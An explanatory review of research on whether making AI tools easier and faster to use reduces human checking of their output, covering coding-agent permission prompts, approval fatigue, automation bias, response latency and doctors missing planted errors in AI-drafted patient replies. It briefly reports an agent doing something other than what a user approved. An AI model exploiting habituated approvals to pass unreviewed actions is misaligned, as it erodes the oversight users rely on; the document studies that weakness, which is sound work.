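# Does making AI tools easier to use reduce human review of their output?

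## What are friction and review, and why might one affect the other?

In software design, friction is the time or effort it takes a user to get from wanting a result to using it. Designers have mostly treated it as a defect. Amazon's One-Click button, for example, makes buying very quick, but *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) points out that it also removes a pause in which the shopper might have decided against the purchase.

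AI tools have pushed the same trend further. A chatbot writes a letter in seconds, an email program offers a ready-made reply, and an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) may need only an occasional click on "allow" from its user. These tools still make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is a person who checks the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, observe that policymakers, developers and the organisations that deploy AI have all settled on this safeguard, but the burden of making it work falls almost entirely on users. It works only if people keep checking when a tool takes almost no effort to use, and whether they do depends a good deal on which kind of effort the designer removed.

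### Three kinds of friction

*Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (Collins, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a friction as a deliberate design element that increases the time, effort or mental load of getting an AI's output. This definition excludes friction that nobody added on purpose, and it groups together several things that a designer can change separately.

Delay is the wait for the waiter to bring the bill. With an AI tool, it is the wait for the output to appear.

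Acceptance effort is what a person must do to put an AI tool's output to use, such as clicking "approve", copying text into a document or answering a question first. For a diner paying a bill, it is counting out cash, typing a PIN or tapping a card.

Checking effort is the time and thought it takes to find out whether something, such as a restaurant bill, is right. A diner can check an itemised bill in half a minute, but checking a bare total at the end of a long evening takes much longer and may mean calling the waiter back.

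An AI tool can become easier to use because its output takes less effort to accept or because it takes less effort to check. Contactless cards made paying a restaurant bill almost effortless, but checking the bill took as much work as before. If the restaurant starts to itemise its bills, checking becomes easier and the effort of paying stays the same. We therefore can't infer much about review just from knowing that a tool has become easier to use.

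### Review and approval

Review means inspecting an output for faults. Approval is the recorded act of letting an output or an action through, whether or not anyone inspected it. A diner who taps a card without reading the bill has approved it without reviewing it. Much of the difficulty in this subject arises because computers record approval clicks automatically, while reading usually leaves no trace.

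A large share of the evidence comes from programming, where teams keep written records of who proposed and approved each change. A program is a collection of text files containing instructions for a computer, and a team keeps one shared master copy. A programmer who wants to change something works on a separate copy and then submits a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can look over before it goes into the master copy. It looks like a document with tracked changes, with deleted and new lines in different colours and room for comments beside them. Colleagues read it and ask for corrections, and somebody approves it. A hurried colleague can also approve it without reading it, and the recorded approval will look the same.

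Coding agents can now propose code changes in place of people. A coding agent is an AI system, such as Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI, that edits files, runs commands and submits code changes with little step-by-step direction. The user describes a goal in ordinary language and the agent picks the steps. Some of those steps are commands, which are typed instructions that take effect at once and may delete a folder or send data over the internet. Many agents therefore stop before such a step and show a permission prompt, a request for the user to approve that one action. Permission prompts appear during the work, often many times an hour, whereas a pull request comes at the end.

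Approval prompts can take much less effort to accept than to check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine. Accepting it takes one click, but judging it means opening setup.py and working out what the code will do, since approving the command authorises all of it. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about such prompts, and one described approving an action and then having the agent do something different from what they expected.

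### How researchers measure review

Since reading leaves so little trace, researchers use stand-ins, and each has its own blind spot.

The approval rate is the easiest measure of review to collect, but it is also the easiest to misread because careful and careless reviewers can have the same rate. If a coding agent shows someone 1,000 permission prompts, 30 of which should be refused, a perfect reviewer refuses exactly those 30 and approves 97%. Someone who reads nothing and refuses 3% of prompts at random also approves 97%, but stops only about one of the 30 dangerous actions, because 3% of 30 is 0.9.

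| Reviewer | Approval rate | Dangerous prompts stopped (of 30) | Harmless prompts refused (of 970) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 97% | 30 | 0 |
| Refuses 3% at random | 97% | about 1 | about 29 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Careful but nervous | 93% | 30 | 40 |
| Refuses 7% at random | 93% | about 2 | about 68 |

Salerno and colleagues cite a 93% approval rate for users of Claude Code, which is compatible with either of the last two rows. We can't interpret an approval rate without knowing how many of the requests were bad, and nobody knows that in real use.

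The table's right-hand columns measure two different mistakes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines overreliance as accepting a wrong AI output and underreliance as rejecting a correct one. Overreliance is more common in the experiments the paper surveys. The catch rate, the share of faulty outputs or dangerous actions that a person stops, covers only overreliance, so someone who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate but gets no work done.

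Time spent looks like a more promising measure of review. Nobody can read a 400-line change in four seconds, so very short times are good evidence that no review took place. Long times are much weaker evidence of review, because the reviewer may have left the window open during lunch. Reviewers also work at different speeds, and an expert may need a tenth of the time a beginner needs.

Comments on a pull request show that somebody read at least part of it. But a reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong may leave no comment, and a simple count gives a remark about spelling the same weight as one about a security hole. Edits to an AI-written draft are an imperfect measure of review for similar reasons. Someone may soften the tone of a letter but miss a false figure, or change nothing because the letter needed no changes.

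Some studies measure a step that comes before review, which is whether people ask for the model's answer at all. Collins and colleagues had 100 people answer 60 multiple-choice questions, with a button that revealed a language model's answer. In one group, a second button appeared on certain topics, together with a reminder of how the person and the model had each scored on that topic. People in this group opened the model's answer less often, and their accuracy hardly changed. They also opened it less often in biology, where the second button never appeared. These results don't show how carefully people inspected an answer once they had opened it.

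The most direct way to measure review is to plant known errors in the output and see who finds them. This gives a catch rate, which review times and comment counts cannot provide. However, invented errors may be easier to spot than the ones an AI system makes by itself, and participants may suspect a trap. If every third output contains a planted error, participants also learn to expect errors, and people who expect errors report more of them.

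Asking people how carefully they check is easy, but their answers are not very trustworthy. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study of code reviewers in which stated intentions differed from actual behaviour. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) write in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* that people can tune out a repeated warning without being aware of it, so they may have nothing to report.

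### When checking pays

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is a choice, made by weighing the effort of checking against what checking is likely to gain, an idea they went on to test in five experiments with mazes. Their argument fits in one line. Checking an output pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the output contains a fault, d the chance that a check finds the fault, L the loss if the fault goes unnoticed, and c the checking cost.

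Suppose an output has a 5% chance of containing a fault, a check takes 2 minutes and finds 60% of faults, and each missed fault wastes 100 minutes. Checking then saves an expected 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3 minutes, which is more than the 2 minutes it takes. If the tool improves until only 2% of its outputs are faulty, the expected saving drops to 1.2 minutes and checking is no longer worthwhile. It becomes worthwhile again if the check is shortened to 1 minute, perhaps by highlighting the lines that matter.

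Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, work out a fuller version for an employee who hands a task to an AI system and redoes it on finding an error. In their model, the net gain from verifying with effort s is

(1 − pₐ) × ((b + ℓ) × p_w − C_w) × φ(s) − C_v(s)

The terms match those in the simple rule: p is 1 − pₐ, the chance that the AI fails; d is φ(s), the chance that effort s uncovers the failure; c is C_v(s), the cost of that effort; and L is the long bracket. Turning a failure into a success is worth b + ℓ to the employee (the benefit of succeeding plus the loss avoided), but the employee's own attempt succeeds only with probability p_w and costs C_w. L is therefore the expected gain from attempting the repair minus the cost of the attempt, and it can be much less than the damage a fault does.

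The employee who skips a check also keeps the time saved. Suppose a missed fault takes up 100 minutes of staff time, but only 30 of those minutes fall on the person who could have caught it. If 5% of outputs have a fault and a check catches 60% of faults, checking saves that person an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 30 = 0.9 minutes. The check takes 2 minutes, so they skip it, even though it would have saved the company an average of 3 minutes. Huang and colleagues stress that a perfectly rational employee would do this, without any bias or misjudgement.

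Behaviour can also change abruptly. In the example with L at 100 minutes, the break-even fault rate is 2 ÷ 60, or about 3.3%. If a tool errs in 3.4% of 1,000 outputs, a rational user checks them all, catches about 20 of the 34 faults and misses 14. If an update then lowers the error rate to 3.3%, checking takes more time than it saves on average, so the user stops, and all 33 faults in the next 1,000 outputs get through. Real users do not know their tool's error rate that precisely, and they differ from one another, so checking across a whole workforce would decline gradually, but a more reliable tool can still leave more faults in the finished work.

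The effort of checking is the only kind of friction in the rule. Delay is left out because it ends before there is anything to check, and acceptance effort is left out because it is the same whether or not the person checks first. If people followed the rule, a designer could remove waits and clicks without reducing review. One exception is when accepting an output involves reading it. Someone who has to retype an answer reads every word in the process, but a "copy" button makes reading a separate task that takes extra effort.

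Delay and acceptance effort can also affect review by changing the volume of output. When output becomes quick and easy to get, people ask for more of it, but the hours available for review stay the same. One hour allows 6 minutes each for 10 outputs, or 1 minute each for 60. Each extra minute spent checking an output finds fewer faults than the minute before. Huang and colleagues offer a standard curve for this, d = 1 − e^(−αs), where s now stands for minutes. If the curve is set so that 2 minutes find 60% of faults, 6 minutes find about 94% and 1 minute finds about 37%. If 5% of outputs contain a fault, a person reviewing 10 outputs misses 0.03 faults in the hour on average, and a person reviewing 60 misses 1.9, which is about sixty times as many faults for six times the output. These figures are illustrative and the exact multiple depends on the curve, but any curve with diminishing returns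 gives more than six. Mitchell and colleagues think users of AI agents already face this problem, because intermediate steps arrive faster than anyone can meaningfully review them.

### What the calculation leaves out

Few people do this calculation before they click. Psychologists have found that behaviour regularly departs from it in several ways, some of which make delay and acceptance effort relevant again.

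One reason ease of use might reduce review is inertia. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction* describes Save More Tomorrow, a savings programme that enrols people automatically and lets them opt out. The programme relies on people's tendency to leave things as they are because changing them takes effort. According to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, Louise David and colleagues at Radboud University analysed more than 100 studies and found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. A draft that an AI tool has already put in the reply box is also a default. Sending it takes one click and replacing it takes ten minutes, so people have a reason to keep it even before they check whether it is right.

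Fluency can also lead readers to underestimate p, the chance that an output is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took the smooth style of ChatGPT's answers, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Style is of some use in judging human writing, since careless work is often carelessly written, but a language model writes false sentences as smoothly as true ones. A reader who judges its output by style will therefore skip checks that would have been worthwhile.

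Fluency is one reason people trust a machine too readily, but they also do so with bare alerts. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, define automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. In the experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants prescribed drugs on a computer, with or without software that alerted them to possible errors. Compared with no software, correct software cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect software raised them by 86.6%. Some of the added errors were omissions, in which the software gave no alert and the participant missed a problem. Others were commissions, in which the participant acted on a false alert. The increase in errors means that participants with incorrect software skipped checks they would otherwise have made.

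Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, people follow the system without consulting contrary evidence that is easy to reach. In the strong form, they know of the contrary evidence and follow the system anyway. Friction such as a pause or an extra question may get people to look at evidence they would have missed, but it does much less for those who have looked and still defer. The EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, mentions automation bias by name and requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to "remain aware" of it, but does not require them to overcome it.

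The rarity of faults may also affect review. In visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag, observers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the original finding by Wolfe and colleagues that people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of trials, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. They distinguish sensitivity, a person's ability to tell targets from clutter, from criterion, the amount of evidence a person wants before answering "yes, there is one". Rarity made people much readier to answer "no", shifting the criterion by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but had no reliable effect on sensitivity.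 The shift was larger in studies that told people after every trial whether they had been right, presumably because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find.

The average is probably too high, since smaller studies reported larger shifts, a common sign that weak results went unpublished. The misses may also have a different cause, wandering attention. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to it, based on a test of 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of trials. The effect may also not carry over from scanning pictures to reading code or a contract. If it does, the cost-benefit rule is wrong to treat p and d as separate numbers. In the figures from Wolfe and colleagues, d falls from 93% to 70% as faults become rare, so people checking a more reliable tool would catch a smaller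 share of its faults.

The same research is relevant to studies that plant errors to test reviewers. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a short period of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report targets during the long periods of rare targets that followed. A study that plants many errors may therefore overstate the share of errors its participants would catch at work.

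### Trust or habituation?

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a prompt or task as it is repeated. It differs from habit, which is a learned action triggered by a cue. The same person can click "allow" out of habit and also be habituated to the prompt, meaning they no longer take it in. The usual term in discussions of AI agents is approval fatigue, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes as users habituating to confirmation prompts and beginning to approve actions without scrutiny. The word "fatigue" groups habituation with ordinary tiredness and having too much to read, although the three need different remedies.

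Habituation is also hard to distinguish from a sensible decision to check less. A user who has approved 500 prompts from a coding agent without a bad outcome might now approve each one in a second because they have learned that p is very low, in which case their behavior follows the cost-benefit rule. They might also do so because they no longer notice the prompts. The approval rate, time spent and catch rate could be identical in both cases. Planting one dangerous prompt would not settle the question either, because a user who has stopped checking for good reasons is just as likely to miss it as one who has stopped noticing.

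*Habituation as optimal filtering* (Gershman, 2024) models an organism that keeps an estimate of how likely a signal is to mean danger. Each harmless repetition lowers the estimate and makes it more certain, so the response fades. This is sensible when the signal is something like rain on a leaf. A permission prompt is different because the same box appears each time, but the danger lies in the text inside it, which changes. Habituation goes wrong when a person learns that the box is harmless and assumes the same of its contents.

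Changing a tool's appearance could help show whether people review its output less because of habituation or because they trust its record. Habituation is specific to the look or sound of what is repeated, so a change of appearance should bring the response back. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* calls this specificity a litmus test and illustrates it with rats that worked to switch on a light. Their effort declined over half an hour, then rose above its starting level when the light moved to the other end of the chamber, so tiredness alone could not explain the decline. Trust based on a tool's record should not respond to a new colour scheme, because that is no evidence that the tool has become less reliable.

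Vance and colleagues tested this on people. They built a phone app store and told the student participants that it was unconnected to the research team. Each weekday for three weeks, participants were to install and rank three apps. Before each installation, a warning listed the app's permissions, which were chosen at random. The researchers had told participants to reject any app with one of four risky permissions, such as deleting photos or charging a credit card, and had quizzed them on the list. The warning always looked the same for 55 participants, while its colours, symbols or animation kept changing for the other 47.

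Both groups began by rejecting 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the group with the unchanging warning rejected 55%, and the group with the changing one rejected 76%. Habituation can explain this 21-point gap, but a reasoned judgement that the store was safe cannot, because both groups faced the same mixture of risks and experienced the same outcomes. Vance and colleagues also found that people were more likely to heed a warning after a day or more without any. This also fits habituation, since a break from warnings gives people no reason to change their opinion of the app store.

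The group with the changing warning still dropped by 11 points. Participants may have grown bored, noticed that risky apps caused them no harm, or got used even to warnings that kept changing. The experiment cannot show how much each of these contributed to the drop. It also used about five warnings a day, far fewer than a busy coding agent can produce in an hour.

The best way to tell justified trust from habituation in an AI tool would be to compare two versions that look alike and ask for approval equally often, but where one makes many more mistakes. If people check less because their trust is justified, checking should decline for the reliable version and hold up for the other, at least among people who have had the chance to see the mistakes. If they check less because of habituation, checking should decline with the number of prompts in both versions. The distinction also matters for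 design. Salerno and colleagues warn against software that treats repeated approvals as a stable preference and stops asking, since the approvals may come from someone who stopped reading many prompts earlier.

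## Do people check more when they have to wait for the answer?

Waiting for an answer may affect how much people check it, although under the cost-benefit rule it should not, because the wait ends before there is anything to check. People may use the wait to think about the question, which gives them an answer of their own to compare with the tool's. They may also take the wait as a sign of how much work went into the answer, and trust the answer more or less as a result. If the wait is long enough, they may turn to something else. Most experiments on waiting have measured what people think of an answer or whether they ask for another, and very few have measured whether people notice that an answer is wrong.

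### Waiting for the first word

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people in the United States a chatbot that paused for 2, 9 or 20 seconds before showing the first word of each answer. Each person had the same pause throughout, and the text then appeared at the same pace for everyone. About half did creation tasks, such as inventing a slogan or filling a gap in an article. The others did advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who wants to become a full-time artist.

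The wait had no measurable effect on any of the six actions the software logged: sending a new prompt, editing an earlier prompt, asking for a new version of an answer, copying text, pasting text and starting a new chat. The type of task mattered more, since people sent 6.2 prompts on average for creation tasks and 5.1 for advice tasks.

None of these actions amounts to review. Someone who copies an answer may have read it closely or not at all, and someone who sends another prompt may have spotted a mistake or may want more slogans. The tasks were also open-ended and the researchers planted no errors, so the experiment couldn't measure what share of errors people caught.

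In this study, people who waited 2 seconds for an answer did not send measurably more prompts than people who waited 20 seconds. This result doesn't support the worry that faster tools lead people to ask for more and so leave them less time to review each answer.

The wait did change what people thought of the answers. On a 7-point scale, they rated the answers' thoughtfulness 5.76 on average after 2-second waits, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. They also found the answers less useful after 2 seconds than after 9 (6.19 against 6.44). GPT-4o wrote all the answers, so these differences come from the wait. They are small, though, and trust ratings did not change measurably.

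Of the 140 participants who later said they had noticed a delay, few reported checking more because of it. Asked how the delay had affected them, about 45% reported little or no effect, and 31% said they had taken it to mean that the AI was thinking or processing. Only five people described using the wait, for instance to reread the instructions. Another 12 said they had changed how they worked, but this group includes people who packed more into each prompt as well as people who double-checked the answers.

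Patience also depends on the setting. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025), people talked aloud with characters in virtual reality, and delays beyond 4 seconds already made the experience worse.

### Streamed and instant answers

Most chatbots stream their answers, so the text appears on screen bit by bit as the model writes it. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied what happens when the same text appears all at once. Their data come from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models side by side, and can vote for the better one.

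In March 2026 the site began storing recent answers to save money. When a visitor asked a question that one of the models had recently answered, the software randomly chose whether to show the stored answer or have the model write a new one, which the visitor watched appear. The developers had meant stored answers to appear gradually too, but because of a bug they appeared in full in a median of 0.3 seconds. New answers to the same set of questions took a median of 4.3 seconds.

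In most data on waiting, fast and slow answers differ in much more than speed, because long answers take longer to write and hard questions get long answers. On compar:IA, the random draw avoided this problem by deciding who got a stored answer. Among people who put the same question to the same model, those who got a stored answer had about as much experience with the site as the others and visited at similar times of day.

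Among votes that picked a winner instead of declaring a tie, an instant answer was 25.8 percentage points less likely to win. Chen and colleagues also found 265 texts that had received such votes both when streamed and when shown all at once. These texts won 57% of the votes when they streamed and 29% when they appeared at once. This second comparison is not fully random, because a text has to stream to one visitor before the site can show the stored copy to another, but it rules out the possibility that the stored texts were worse.

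Voters could attach labels to their choice, and they called the same text "incorrect" more often when it appeared at once, by 7 percentage points relative to the answer beside it. This does not show that instant answers made people check more carefully. The researchers did not establish which answers were wrong, so some of these voters may have caught a fault and others may have rejected a right answer. Voters also called the instant version less complete, although the text was identical, so much of the extra criticism probably did not come from closer reading. Chen and colleagues caution that the labels show how people justify a vote, which may differ from what they believe about any particular claim.

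They offer two explanations for the result. People may value work they can see being done, which would make streamed answers more popular without making anyone read them more carefully. Or streamed text may be easier to follory than a block that appears all at once. If so, the block encourages skimming, and streaming might help people notice faults. The votes can't show which explanation is right. Many of the questions were also very simple, such as the capital of France, and the ten most common prompts made up 62% of the answers in the random draw, so people may treat a long report differently.

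Chen and colleagues used server congestion to study longer waits among streamed answers. When many people use an AI company's servers at once, its models answer everyone more slowly, so a visitor who arrives on a busy day waits longer for reasons unrelated to the question. The researchers calculated how long each answer took compared with what was usual for that model and that amount of text. To isolate the delay caused by congestion, they then looked at how slow the same model had been for other visitors that day. The method assumes that busy days affect visitors only by making them wait longer. This seems roughly right, since people's questions were not longer on busy days, although the models produced somewhat less reasoning text.

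Across 324,029 conversations, slower answers were not detectably more likely to win. The estimated effect of doubling the wait ranges from a 5.4-percentage-point drop in the chance of winning to a 1.4-point gain. This does not contradict the ratings that Tan and colleagues collected, because they delayed only the first word, whereas congestion lengthened the whole time up to the last word. People may take a pause before an answer as a sign of thought, but see text that appears slowly as merely slow.

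Waiting did make people less likely to continue the conversation. Doubling the wait lowered the chance of a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23%. Nearly all of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations, where waits were typically about one to two minutes. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that offered free ChatGPT access. Across 4.4 million replies, waiting nearly three times as long lowered the chance of another message by about 1.8 points, from a base of 39%. That estimate comes mainly from older models, and the effect of congestion for the GPT-4 generation is too uncertain to support a conclusion.

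Fewer follow-up questions may not mean fewer checks, because the data do not separate questions that check an answer, such as "Are you sure about that date?", from other requests, such as "now make it rhyme". But people often check a chatbot's answer by asking the chatbot about it, and each question then means another wait. A slower tool makes this kind of checking take longer, which gives people a reason to leave a doubtful answer unchecked.

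### Does a slow answer earn more trust?

If slower answers seem more thoughtful, then under the cost-benefit rule people have less reason to check them. With the break-even fault rate of 3.3% from the earlier example, a user who believes that 4% of answers are faulty will check them. If a pause before each answer persuades the user that the figure is closer to 3%, they will stop checking, even though the answers are no better than before.

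Tan and colleagues warn that people may trust a slow answer too much because it looks carefully considered. They see a greater risk for beginners, who have less knowledge to check the answer against. Some of that trust would be reasonable, since many AI companies now offer slower models that work longer on a problem and often answer better. But a pause that a designer adds for effect looks the same to users and is no sign of a better answer. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, longer waits raised ratings of thoughtfulness but not of trust, so the risk remains a plausible guess.

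Older research on prediction software found that delay could also reduce trust. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, ran seven studies with 1,928 people. In most of them, participants read that a colleague or an algorithm had made a prediction "immediately" or "after a long pause", and then judged how accurate it was. In one study with 486 people, an algorithm's slow sales predictions scored 4.69 out of 7 and its fast ones 4.91. The pattern reversed for human colleagues, whose slow predictions scored much higher than their fast ones, at 4.85 and 3.34.

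In the last study, 200 people saw an algorithm's predictions for 12 football matches, each with a response time of either about 1 to 3 seconds or about 11 to 13 seconds. They then picked three predictions to bet on and won 5 pence for each that came true. Of the 600 picks, 63.5% went to fast predictions. The researchers assigned the times at random, so speed was unrelated to the quality of the predictions.

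Efendić and colleagues attribute the contrast between people and algorithms to how hard the task seems for each. Most participants thought that predicting sales was difficult for a person but easy for an algorithm, so a slow prediction from an algorithm was not reassuring. When the researchers described a prediction as very difficult because little information was available, participants judged slow predictions more accurate than fast ones. Perceived difficulty may also explain why Tan and colleagues found the opposite pattern with a chatbot, since a career decision seems hard enough that taking 20 seconds over it looks careful.

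Task difficulty may not be the whole explanation. *The Role of Response Time for Algorithm Aversion* (Lebedeva, Kornowicz and colleagues, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment in which 116 students could take advice from an AI and were paid according to their performance. They were less reluctant to use the advice when response times were long, whether the task called for quick intuition or slow reasoning. Another difference is that most participants in the studies by Efendić and colleagues only read about a delay.

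Whichever way trust moves, it is a poor guide to checking. People who trust a tool more will accept more of its right answers and more of its wrong ones, and people who trust it less will reject more of both. Better checking leaves a different pattern:

| Effect of the wait | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| People trust the tool more | More | More |
| People trust the tool less | Fewer | Fewer |
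| People check more carefully | As many or more | Fewer |

An experiment has to include both good and bad advice to distinguish these. *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) included both in a series of online and in-person studies. Participants made simple visual judgements with help from an algorithm that was either good or bad at the task and either fast or slow to respond. When it was slow, people followed the good algorithm more and the bad one "somewhat less". This is the pattern in the bottom row, and the best evidence that a wait can improve judgement. However, only the second effect concerns catching errors, and the paper words it cautiously.

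In interviews, participants said they used the wait to think about the task and compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's, which suggests how the delay had its effect. They could do this because the task was one a person can judge by looking at a picture. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a 60-page contract can't work out their own summary while they wait, so they have nothing to compare the chatbot's with. Park and colleagues suggest that slower software might be worthwhile for decisions as serious as parole, but assessing a parole file is much more like summarising the contract than judging a picture.

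### Time to wait and time to think

More time can also help after the answer has appeared. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass or fail a course. Participants first practised on 15 cases and learned the right answer each time. They then saw 36 more students, each with an AI prediction already on the screen, and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each, without being able to move on early. In eight cases the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction.

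People disagreed with 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25 seconds. There were only two possible answers, so disagreeing meant catching the error. The estimated gain from the extra 15 seconds is rough, with a statistical range of about 2 to 27 percentage points.

The extra time was much less help in catching the AI's own mistakes. Of the predictions that participants saw, 58.3% were correct, so 7 of the 28 unaltered ones were also wrong. Participants disagreed with only about 10% of those 28, or roughly three, however long they had. Even if all of those disagreements were with wrong predictions, participants still accepted more than half of the AI's own mistakes. Thinking for longer helped more with the reversed cases, which the AI had originally got right, because practice had given people enough of an idea of the right answer to see the problem.

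People can't use a chatbot's delay to check its answer, because the answer hasn't appeared yet. Once it appears, most users can read for as long as they like, whether it took 2 seconds or 20. In the experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, by contrast, the clock ran while people could look at both the evidence and the AI's answer. The shortest time limit was also tight, because the researchers set it at roughly the minimum that the task needed. The result may therefore show that hurrying people makes them miss errors, without showing that slowing them beyond a comfortable pace helps.

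Waiting can reduce review when people are short of time. Someone with an hour to get and check 30 answers, one after another, has 2 minutes for each. If each answer takes 20 seconds to appear, that leaves 1 minute 40 seconds to check it.

A forced wait can still be useful if people spend it forming their own view, though the benefit then comes from the thinking rather than the wait itself. Buçinca and colleagues tested a forced wait along with other deliberate frictions. In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues gave people 25 seconds when the AI was unsure and 10 seconds when it was confident. Overall performance was about the same as when the researchers divided the time equally or at random. However, people were better at resisting the AI's wrong answers in the low-confidence cases if they also saw how confident it was.

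### When the wait lasts minutes or hours

Coding agents and other AI agents often work for minutes at a time, and users can check the work while they wait. Most agents show a running record of their reasoning and actions, so a user who watches can stop a mistake before the agent finishes.

Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents every day. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions, and one had stopped a run after noticing the agent "looking at the wrong folder". But they mostly found the running record too dense to follow. One participant without a technical background had given up on judging it, saying, "I basically trust it." People can review the agent's work as it runs, but checking takes so much effort that few can do much of it.

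Eleven of the 12 also said they switched to other work while waiting, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. Pu and colleagues then observed 16 people from a large technology company using agents to build small web tools or generate videos. With the ordinary interface, half of the waits were longer than 76 seconds. People left the agent's browser tab during 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of the waiting time in other tabs. These figures may understate how much people switch away during ordinary work, since the participants were sharing their screens with a researcher and describing their thoughts aloud.

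Leaving while the agent runs is not always bad for review, since some participants wanted to use the time to review other people's code. But a person who comes back to a finished run has to remember what they asked for and work out what the agent did, which adds to the work of checking.

The same 16 people also worked with a side panel that listed choices the agent had made without instructions, such as the formula it had picked to calculate how many dishes a party needs. With the panel, they left the tab in only 7 of 63 waits. Some noticed gaps in their own instructions that they would otherwise have found only in the finished product. Participants also reported more mental effort, partly because they had to work out how the panel's suggestions related to the agent's work. The panel kept people's attention on the task, but it is unclear whether it improved their checking, because Pu and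 colleagues did not plant errors or count how many faults people caught.

There seem to be no experiments on whether people check results more or less carefully when a run lasts hours. Tan and colleagues list such runs as a subject for future research. Few people will watch a three-hour run from start to finish, so most review has to happen afterwards, when there is far more to read and the user may have spent the time on something else.

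## Do people inspect a draft that is already filled in for them?

An AI tool often puts its draft where the user would have written their own, such as in the reply box under a patient's message or the file a programmer is editing. As with other defaults, people may keep it out of inertia. The user is the first person to see the draft and, for a message to a patient, usually the last to see it before it goes out.

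### Draft replies to patients

Many clinics let patients write to their doctor online, and some now use software that drafts the replies. Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors notice errors in such drafts, in a simulation published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area saw 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written draft reply. Four of the drafts contained planted errors, either false statements or harmful omissions.

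On average, the physicians missed the errors in 66.6% of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed any given error, and only one addressed all four. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts went out unedited. Subtracting that from the 66.6% leaves about 22% to 32% in which a physician edited the draft but left the error in. Measuring review by counting edits would count those drafts as checked.

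In a survey, 90% of the 20 physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% (15) called them safe to use. Only one physician caught every error, so at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had missed an error.

Physicians may do better or worse than this at work. Four faulty drafts in 18 is a lot, and research on rare targets suggests that people would miss a larger share if faults were less common. But no one could be harmed in the simulation, so the physicians had less reason to look things up than they would with a real patient. All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes they would have made writing the replies themselves.

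### Why doctors ignore most drafts and still miss errors

Although doctors let through two-thirds of faulty drafts, staff in real clinics leave most AI drafts unused. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of these tools. Staff used 12% of drafts in one health system and 20% in another. In a third, they used 17.5%, rising to 35.8% in a later period, and clinicians there used 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found a similar rate of 19.4% among 75 healthcare professionals in New York.

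*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed a Dutch hospital for 16 weeks, and use looks higher there. The software showed clinicians each draft and let them start from it or from a blank box. They started 58% of 919 replies from the draft, but only 43% of those, or about a quarter of all replies, kept more than a tenth of its text by the researchers' main measure. That measure may understate how much of the text survived. A second measure was the share of the draft's words that reappeared in the reply. Its median was 86% for drafts that clinicians mostly kept, 58% for drafts they had supposedly thrown away, and 16% for replies that started blank.

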